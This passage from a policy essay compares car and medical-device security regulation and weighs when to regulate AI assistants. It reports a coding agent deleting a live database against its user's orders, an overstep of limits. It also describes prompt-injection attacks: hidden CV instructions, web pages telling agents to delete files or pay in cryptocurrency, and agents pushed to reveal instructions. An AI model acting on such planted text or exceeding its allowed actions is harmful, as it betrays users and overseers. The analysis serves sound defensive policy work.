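UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of sale in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it. It took effect in January 2021. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to nearly all new vehicles since July 2024, with extra time for models made in small numbers. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* reports that Great Britain has applied it to new types since June 2026.

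An approval authority first checks that the manufacturer has the required "cyber security management system", meaning documented processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks on cars already sold, and responding to them. The British agency describes this check as an audit that involves interviews as well as documents. The certificate lasts at most three years.

The authority then examines each type of vehicle. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), it checks the manufacturer's risk assessment, control over suppliers, design protections, and the car's ability to record evidence of an attack. It also tests a vehicle to see whether a sample of the documented protections is there. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat on the Regulation's list, tested too little, or withheld information the authority needed.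 After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

This is a rule about process, but it avoids the main loophole in Comiter's compliance programme because the company cannot accept a serious risk and sell the car anyway. Authorities must also tell each other what methods and minimum levels they apply, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to find a lenient authority. However, the testing concentrates on risks rated as high in the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a risk that the manufacturer underrated may get little attention.

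The Regulation's most visible effect was on old models. S&P Global Mobility, an industry analyst, estimated in July 2024 that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car. It confirmed that the Regulation had affected five of the nine models reported in the press: the Porsche Boxster, Cayman and Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, adds Volkswagen's Up and Transporter T6.1 van. Volkswagen told him it dropped the van because of the cost of compliance, so the Regulation probably affected at least seven models.

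A cost of $1 million would add only $10 per car to a model that sells 100,000 a year. The actual cost may have been much higher for some models, which Volkswagen's brand chief said would have needed a completely new electronic architecture. But Volkswagen also said the van was near the end of its life and its successors were already on sale. The Regulation therefore seems mostly to have brought forward the retirement of ageing models. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that it had lost no models.

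Porsche kept selling its three withdrawn models in Britain, according to Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024). Cars already on European roads also stayed in use. Nobody appears to have measured whether approved vehicles suffer fewer attacks, and it may be years before anyone can, because older cars will remain in use alongside them. It is also unsettled how long the duties last. A document listed on GlobalAutoRegs contains a question to the UN's vehicle experts about their legal basis for imposing duties after a model's production has ended.

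### The pacemaker update of 2017

The FDA began by advising manufacturers in 2014 to consider security when designing a device and to describe their precautions when applying to sell it. In 2016 it added guidance on devices already in use. Under that guidance, a manufacturer could avoid some formal reports to the agency if it told customers about a dangerous flaw within 30 days, fixed it within 60, shared information with others in the industry, and knew of no deaths or serious injuries.

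In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report on flaws in heart devices made by St Jude Medical. St Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). The FDA first warned the public in January 2017, and a software update for the pacemakers followed in August, according to ECRI (2017). By then Abbott had bought St Jude. The agency said an attacker could drain a pacemaker's battery or make it pace the heart wrongly.

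About 465,000 people in the United States had one of these pacemakers. News reports called the action a recall, but nobody had to have surgery. Patients could get the update in about three minutes during a clinic visit. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the devices, and neither knew of any patient harmed by an attacker, according to the American Hospital Association (2017).

The update itself could completely disable a pacemaker. Based on the company's earlier updates, the FDA put the chance of this at 0.003%, or about 14 pacemakers if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update. The agency therefore told doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient instead of insisting on the update. Retraining a model to remove a flaw carries a similar but milder risk.

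### Section 524B

Congress made security a legal duty in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section has applied since 29 March 2023 to "cyber devices", broadly, medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes the guidance the FDA issued that September to explain the new duties.

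A medical device manufacturer must now submit a plan for handling flaws after sale and a "software bill of materials", which lists the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, according to a summary by Alavoodin, a regulatory specialist. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that this assurance must cover "related systems" as well as the device. The requirement can therefore extend to the hospital network or update server that a device relies on.

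"Reasonable assurance" is no more precise than the "appropriate" level in the EU's AI Act. But an FDA reviewer decides what it means for each device, and the manufacturer has to satisfy that reviewer before selling the device. The FDA has also revised its guidance twice since 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) added advice on the new law, and FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) replaced it about seven months later. The second revision mainly updated references to match new quality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The manual for FDA inspectors has included a section on cybersecurity since February 2026, according to Exponent (2026).

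Much less information is available about the results. The FDA initially said it would generally not refuse submissions just because security documents were missing, but that grace period ended in October 2023. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells help with these submissions, says that missing information can now put a submission on hold. The agency does not seem to have published how many submissions it has refused or delayed on security grounds. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how many weak designs the law has stopped or how much it has delayed manufacturers of good ones.

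The law applies when a manufacturer submits a new device, or a change that needs review, so it does little about older equipment. In January 2025 the FDA warned hospitals about a backdoor in a patient monitor that the Chinese company Contec was already selling before the law took effect. No patch was available, so the agency told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring. Hospitals could do this without repairing the monitors, much as an integrator can remove a language model's access to tools without fixing the model.

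### Altered road signs and lane markings

An attacker can also change what a car's camera sees without tampering with the car's electronics. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on a road to lead a Tesla's driver assistance system into the wrong lane. In 2020 researchers at McAfee stuck a strip of tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera in an older Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car started to speed up.

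It is doubtful that Regulation 155 covers such attacks. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a piece of tape on a sign is not clearly such a threat. Its list of threats includes false radio messages, stolen encryption keys and even a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor, but does not mention altered signs, lane markings, poisoned training data or trained models. However, manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", so an assessor who knew about the Tesla experiments could ask what the manufacturer had done about them.

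The Regulation's standard defence against false messages would not help here, because it requires a vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic, and a road sign carries nothing to verify. The entry on tampering with monitoring systems includes a more useful measure, comparing data from different sources. A car could compare the speed limit on the sign with the one in its map, and slow down or alert the driver if the two differ.

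The UN's rules on automated driving do not clearly fill the gap. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals with cyberattacks by requiring compliance with Regulation 155. Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management to the authority every three years and to report yearly on how their systems perform, according to the document listed on GlobalAutoRegs. Such reports might reveal that a system often misreads signs, but the manufacturer might not be able to tell whether somebody had altered the signs on purpose.

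A safety regulator may not need to know whether a change was deliberate or accidental, because the driver is in the same danger either way. A rule could require the car to cope with both. NHTSA can likewise recall a car whose driver assistance is unsafe, whatever the reason. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent out a software update wirelessly, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that a recall can change the product around a model without repairing the model.

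### Altered scans

In 2019 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on medical images. Clark's *Addressing the Vectors for Attack on Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes how they altered a photograph of a harmless mole in ways that people could not see. A model that had classified the original correctly then classified the altered version as malignant with 100% confidence. Simply rotating a picture could also make the model misclassify it. The most plausible attacker may be someone inside the health system, since a false diagnosis can justify billing for unnecessary treatment.

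In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that directly addresses such attacks. The draft lists data poisoning, "model evasion" (its term for adversarial examples), model theft, leaks of training data and several other threats. To counter poisoning, the FDA suggests that manufacturers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies, and use digital fingerprints to detect changes. To counter evasion, it suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs.

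It also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. This is sound advice because research has repeatedly found a tension between robustness and accuracy, contrary to Clark's claim that such training makes systems generally more accurate. A diagnostic system that resists a rare attack but misses more cancers could do patients more harm than good.

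The draft's minimum tests are less convincing. It calls for penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and "fuzz" testing, in which a program sends the device malformed data. Fuzz testing would probably miss the altered mole photograph because the file is well formed, and so would a check that inputs look as expected. Penetration testers might find the problem if the manufacturer asked them to attack the model, but the draft does not require this. It also sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

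The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finishing it and drafting advice on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

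FDA reviewers began asking about threats to machine learning devices before the text was final. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in questions about poisoning and other such threats. It says the questions sometimes surprise companies whose products have only a USB port and no internet connection. The firm sells advice to such companies, but it sees the FDA's questions first-hand. The FDA has also recognised a technical report from AAMI, a medical technology association, that describes 15 types of threat to machine learning devices.

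### Approval before sale and recall after discovery

Recalls reached products that people already owned, while the new approval rules took years and mostly apply to new ones.

| Measure | When it began | Products it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep recall | Within days of the July 2015 demonstration | 1.4 million cars already sold |
| Pacemaker update | A year after the August 2016 report | 465,000 devices already in patients |
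| UN Regulation 155 in the EU | July 2022 for new types, July 2024 for nearly all new vehicles | New vehicles |
| Section 524B | March 2023 | New devices and changes that need review |

Costs are harder to compare. If updating each vehicle in the Jeep recall had cost $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would have been $28 million, far more than S&P's estimate of about $1 million for securing an old model in advance. But every model has to go through approval, including those that nobody would have hacked, while a manufacturer pays for a recall only when someone finds a flaw. Approval is therefore the better choice where serious flaws are common or where a late repair is dangerous, as it is for pacemakers. It cannot replace the power to recall, however, because some flaws will get through.

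Recalls adapt well to new attacks because the regulator doesn't need to have predicted them. For example, NHTSA had no rule about open ports on entertainment systems in 2015. But a recall depends on the manufacturer having a useful remedy, such as an update, a replacement or a refund. If every machine learning model of a given kind has the same weakness, the remedy may have to be restricting what the product does.

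The written text of approval rules adapts more slowly. Regulation 155's list of threats still omitted attacks on trained models in January 2025, more than five years after the stickers fooled the Tesla. The FDA's experience suggests that expert reviewers can make up for some of this delay by asking about new threats before the official guidance is finished. But a company may then learn what the regulator wants only after it has designed the product.

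### What depends on a strong regulator

Much of this would be hard to copy for the mail assistant. A car manufacturer answers an assessor's questions because it cannot sell the car without approval, but no agency has to approve office software. An FDA reviewer can also judge a device against one medical purpose and a fairly clear set of possible injuries, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether an integrator will use it to sort recipes or open tax records.

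Recalls also rely on records of who has the product. Clinics keep track of patients with pacemakers, and states register cars, so FCA could reach nearly every owner within two years. An integrator can update a hosted assistant even faster, but the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know whom to contact.

Some of the paperwork would be easier to transfer to machine learning. An integrator could list the models and other components in its product, plan how to handle flaws after sale, and report each year on attacks and on whether its defences still work. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, customers could use the list to check whether their products contain that model. A large customer could demand all of these documents in a contract and hire experts to read them, but the accounting firm would probably have to trust the integrator.

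## Does acting early cost more than waiting?

Europe began to require cybersecurity in new types of car in July 2022, seven years after two researchers took control of a Jeep. The delay gave regulators time to work out what a good rule should contain, but manufacturers sold millions of cars in the meantime. Legislators face a similar choice with machine learning. They may require the wrong precautions if they write a rule now, but if they wait, thousands of firms may already depend on products that the rule would change.

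### Collingridge's dilemma and option value

Scholars call the problem of when to regulate a new technology Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) explains Collingridge's argument that nobody can foresee how a technology will affect society while it is still new. By the time people discover the harmful effects, too many businesses and users rely on the technology for anyone to change it easily. The legal scholar Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and concludes that the question is when to regulate, not whether.

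Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but sometimes manageable. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often did well when they already understood how a product caused harm, even if the product itself was new. Prompt injection partly fits this description. Mail assistants are new, but engineers have known since 2022 how a hostile message can make one act against its user. However, Parson also lists AI among the technologies defined so loosely that one name covers very different risks. A rule for assistants that read mail from strangers and can send files is therefore more likely to fit the risk than a rule for "AI".

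In economics, option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a pollution policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton of pollution does half as much damage as expected or one and a half times as much. If the government waits and then acts only if the damage is high, it comes out $87 million ahead, because it doesn't risk spending $2 billion on a small problem.

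Pindyck points out that unrecoverable compliance costs are a reason to wait, while irreversible damage is a reason to act early. When he assumes the government can recover 90% of the cost by repealing the policy, acting at once becomes $98 million better than waiting. The mail assistant involves both kinds of irreversibility. Nobody can recall a stolen tax record, and an integrator cannot recover what it spent on an audit, although it can restore a disabled permission in minutes.

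### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks on a type of product cause harm of 100 a year. A good rule would cut the harm by 60% and a poor one by 10%. Either rule would cost companies 30 a year. Legislators have a 40% chance of choosing the good rule now and an 80% chance after three years.

Acting now would reduce expected harm by 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 a year, which only just covers the cost of compliance. Acting in three years would reduce it by 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 a year, for a net gain of 20. The table also shows the results if the harm is 200 a year.

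| Net gain per year | Harm of 100 a year | Harm of 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen now | 0 | 30 |
| Rule chosen after three years | 20 | 70 |

With harm of 100, there is no reason to hurry. With harm of 200, the answer depends on whether legislators can correct a mistake. If they can revise the rule after three years using what they have learned, they gain 30 a year until then and 70 a year afterwards. If they wait, they gain nothing for three years and 70 a year afterwards, so acting early is better by 90, less the cost of revision.

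If they cannot revise the rule, acting early gains 30 a year indefinitely. After *t* years the total is 30*t*, compared with 70(*t* − 3) for waiting. The two are equal after 5.25 years, and from then on waiting is better.

More generally, if the yearly harm is *H*, acting now yields 0.3*H* − 30 a year, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is above 100. This ignores discounting and assumes that legislators learn just by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, by which they mean using the technology more widely. Similarly, legislators may have to enforce a rule to learn whether it works. If their chance of choosing the good rule stays at 0.4 until they try one, waiting when *H* is 200 loses 90, and they learn nothing from it.

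Knowledge can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when to do safety research as AI advances, finds that waiting is worthwhile only if research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings lose their value in the meantime. Lessons from training one model to resist attacks may well stop being useful when a new model replaces it. Limits on what an assistant can send should last longer because they do not depend on the model.

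### Harm in the field and demonstrations in the laboratory

Nobody knows the real value of *H*, but some counts of incidents now exist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of incidents from 2022 to early September 2026, mostly involving AI agents. It records separately whether each incident harmed a real person or organisation.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
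|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of these records are disclosures or demonstrations, and almost none of those involved real harm. In one exception, somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

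Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 56 were attacks or attempts in the wild, and 44 of these caused harm. Fewer than 44 may have been successful attacks on products, because the registry also includes misuse by the agent's own user.

In other ways the count is almost certainly too low. A leak through an assistant can look like ordinary work, so the victim may never notice it. The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, six days after the registry's cut-off date. Kumar and colleagues searched only in English and counted each campaign once, however many victims it had. The true number would be about 440 if one harmful attack in ten became public, and about 44,000 if one in a thousand did.

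The registry's counts also depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the counts to estimate how often agents fail. They have a commercial interest in the subject because their employer sells security products for agents, but they count real harm separately from demonstrations, which makes the problem look smaller than a single total would.

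Machine learning systems can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. A rule limiting what agents can do without approval might prevent some of these accidents as well as attacks. If so, an estimate that counts only attacks would understate the rule's benefits.

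### How often people try

Job applications provide a rare estimate of how often people attempt prompt injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a computer could extract but a human reader could not see, such as white letters on a white page. About 1% of the CVs, or roughly 2,000, contained such text.

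More than 90% of this hidden text was only material such as lists of skills, with no instructions to the model. Fewer than about 200 CVs, or one in 1,000, therefore contained a hidden instruction like the one in David C's example. The share of CVs with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly, although the number of these CVs kept growing because people submitted more CVs overall. Zhang and colleagues measured attempts, not how many applicants got an interview this way. Job applicants may also behave very differently from thieves who want tax records.

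Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google found a 32% rise in malicious instructions planted on the public web between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google thought this was unlikely to work. Most of the people planting instructions seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Google left social media for a separate study. It also had to discard many false alarms, because research papers and security articles often quote such instructions.

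*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Legitimate companies have tried the method too. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. In December, it said it would stop (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

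Laboratory results are much more alarming. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Such demonstrations are good evidence that a capable attacker could do a lot of harm, but they cannot show that *H* is already high enough to justify an early rule.

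### How quickly agents become entrenched

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as mainstream, used to write software, run business activities and automate everyday tasks. In a McKinsey survey from summer 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with agents. About 31% of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used agents at work. These figures are more than a year old and are probably too low for late 2026.

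Adoption differs by type of access. By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft's Copilot, which can read mail. OpenAI didn't introduce purchases inside ChatGPT until September 2025, starting with American users and sellers on Etsy. A rule about payments could therefore still come fairly early, while a rule about mail would have to change products that many firms already use.

Software that runs on the seller's servers is easy to change, so the main obstacle is how customers have arranged their work around it. If the accounting firm has laid off the clerk who used to sort its mail, it will resist an assistant that needs approval for every message. Suppose three years of this dependence raises the yearly compliance cost in the worked example from 30 to 50. With harm of 200, waiting then yields 50 a year instead of 70, and an early rule that nobody can revise stays ahead of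 waiting for 7.5 years instead of 5.25.

### Cheaper attacks

Waiting is also worse if the harm grows in the meantime, and AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4 public descriptions of 15 known software flaws. It exploited 13 of them at an average cost of about $8.80 per successful attack, compared with their estimate of $25 for a human expert. Without the descriptions it exploited only one, so it was then much better at exploiting a known flaw than at finding a new one.

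By August 2025 automated systems could find new flaws too. In the final of a contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 they had not known about. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also wrote patches for most of the planted flaws, so cheaper discovery helps defenders as well.

However, attackers may benefit sooner. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and finds that agents built for attack act more independently than agents built for defence, which often must wait for human approval. One system it describes succeeded in more than 60% of its attempts to exploit flaws, across several models. The survey also finds that much of an attacking agent's power comes from the software around the model. A model that refuses a harmful task when asked directly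 may still perform it as part of such a system.

Most of this research concerns ordinary software, where a defender who finds a flaw can usually repair it. Repairs to machine learning systems often leave the underlying weakness in place, so it is more worrying when their flaws are easy to find.

In the worked example, suppose that cheaper attacks raise the harm from 100 in the first year to 150 in the second and 200 in the third. A rule adopted at the start yields a gain of 0 in the first year, 15 in the second and 30 in the third. If legislators can revise the rule easily, acting early is worth 45 in total.

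### What the AI Act was expected to cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations that used such a system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

In a supporting study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated higher costs for some companies. They put the Act's five main requirements at about €29,000 a year per system, including nearly €11,000 for accuracy and robustness. A company without a quality management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A seller with 10,000 customers could recover €330,000 by charging each of them €33, but a start-up with 100 customers would have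 to charge each €3,300.

Economists made these estimates before anyone had written the technical standards, so the true cost of Article 15 is still unknown. The standards bodies missed their original deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, had just appeared and that the others were still in development. Companies that prepared for the original compliance date of August 2026 may have to redo some of the work.

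Rules written early may also fit later systems poorly. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before language model agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system whose boundaries are clear when it goes into use, whose risks stay fairly stable, and whose makers and users have distinct roles. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. When Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A good accuracy score on a fixed set of questions would not have ruled out such behavior.

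### The reversal on password expiry

Rules about changing passwords show how long a poor security rule can last. In 1985 a US Department of Defense guideline called for periodic password changes. This seemed sensible because a thief could use a stolen password only until the next change. Many organisations came to require a new password every 90 days.

People who were required to change their passwords regularly made small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 at the end with a 2. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied passwords from more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners had been required to change them every three months. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew the old password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts.

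In 2017 NIST advised organisations not to require regular password changes unless there was evidence that somebody had obtained the password. The payment card industry's 2024 standard still listed a change every 90 days as one of two acceptable ways to protect an account that has only a password. In 2025, 40 years after the Defense Department's guideline, NIST prohibited requiring regular changes in its standard.

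Mandatory password changes took each person little time, but the time added up. If a change takes five minutes, a firm that requires four a year from each of its 1,000 employees loses about 330 hours of work annually. The rule also gave companies a requirement that was easy to check but not effective. A 2017 law requiring one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner later broke could have imposed the same kind of requirement on machine learning.

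Rules can become entrenched just as technologies can, because auditors put them on checklists and companies build systems around them. In the worked example, suppose the harm is 200 and there is only an even chance that legislators will revise an early rule after three years. From then on, the expected gain is 50 a year for acting early and 70 for waiting, so the early rule's lead of 90 lasts another four and a half years. That is still a long time in this field, but the argument for acting early depends heavily on whether someone will correct the rule.

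### Expiry dates and reviews

Giving a rule an expiry date makes legislators more likely to correct it if it turns out to be poor, because it lapses unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. But good rules can lapse too. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

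An expiry date also affects what companies do beforehand. Pindyck notes that firms would probably delay some investments if they expected a policy to end. In the last year before a rule expired, an integrator might put off redesigning its assistant. This matters less for cheap measures, such as changing a default setting, than for expensive ones.

A compulsory review keeps the rule in force while officials examine it, so the rule doesn't lapse by accident. But a review is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. As adopted, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses only in areas already on the list, so adding a general mail assistant would require new legislation. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, which is quick, but it only postponed Article 15.

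Parson argues that early controls must be able to tighten, loosen or change scope as knowledge improves, and that technically competent bodies should have more authority to make those changes. He acknowledges that this takes some power from elected legislators. As a compromise, the legislature could require assistants to protect private data from strangers' instructions, and an agency could update the list of required precautions.

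### Staged limits and high-stakes uses

Regulators could also limit how fast a product spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, with the regulator deciding whether to raise the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives society the best worst-case result, even if the company knows more than the regulator and does not bear all of the harm. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later. A company may choose to grow more slowly than the cap allows, which preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

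A regulator might let the mail assistant's integrator turn on automatic file sending for 1,000 firms, and then for 10,000 if few problems appeared. The argument for such a cap comes from a theoretical model, which assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. But an integrator can withdraw a permission from a hosted assistant, so the case for a strict cap is weaker there than for a machine learning model that anyone can download.

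*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) compares similar limits to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament. But sandboxes are voluntary, so the most careless companies may stay away.

Limiting a rule to high-stakes products can change the calculation even more. Suppose a fifth of the products in the worked example account for 80% of the harm. A rule for those products alone would cost 6 a year instead of 30. They cause 80 of the total harm of 100, and the rule would reduce that by an expected 30%, or 24. The net gain from acting now would be 18 a year, compared with zero for the broad rule.

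The incident records are not good enough to show whether harm is this concentrated, but there is good reason to expect it. An assistant can leak little unless it can access private files, read text written by strangers and send data out. A rule could therefore apply only to products that can do all three. This would include the mail assistant, which the AI Act's list of uses probably misses, but not a tool that summarises public reports, even if it ran on the same model.

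### A trigger that regulators could observe

A legislature could also pass a rule now and have it take effect only when a defined event occurs. The Commission originally planned to use such a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk rules, linking them to the completion of standards. This would have ensured that companies had standards to follow, but the trigger did not depend on how much harm was occurring.

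The number of reported attacks would probably be a bad trigger for regulation. Companies would have a reason not to look for leaks, and thousands of records might already have leaked by the time the reports reached the threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easier to verify, but regulators could learn little from it about an assistant's access to files and mail.

A better trigger would be the number of organisations that use a product able to read private files, read strangers' messages and send data out. The integrator can count these customers from its own settings and billing records, and a regulator can check the figure. For example, once a product had 1,000 customers, its integrator might have to turn off automatic sending by default and keep logs that investigators could use. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and the law would have to stop companies from splitting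 one product into several to stay below it.

Regulators could add a trigger based on attacks if they measured attacks directly. Integrators could scan a random sample of incoming messages for planted instructions, much as Zhang and colleagues did with CVs, and check the logs for whether the assistant followed any. This would also supply the missing figure for how often people attack.

The sample would have to be very large. If auditors checked 300,000 messages and found none that the assistant had wrongly obeyed, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. But if 10,000 firms each received 10,000 messages a year, that rate could still mean up to 1,000 successful attacks a year. Software would have to do most of the scanning, with people checking only the suspicious messages. The software would miss an email like the false travel approval described by Abdelnabi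 and Bagdasarian, which contains no hidden text or obvious command. A trigger based on the number of customers avoids this problem because it can take effect before anyone detects an attack.
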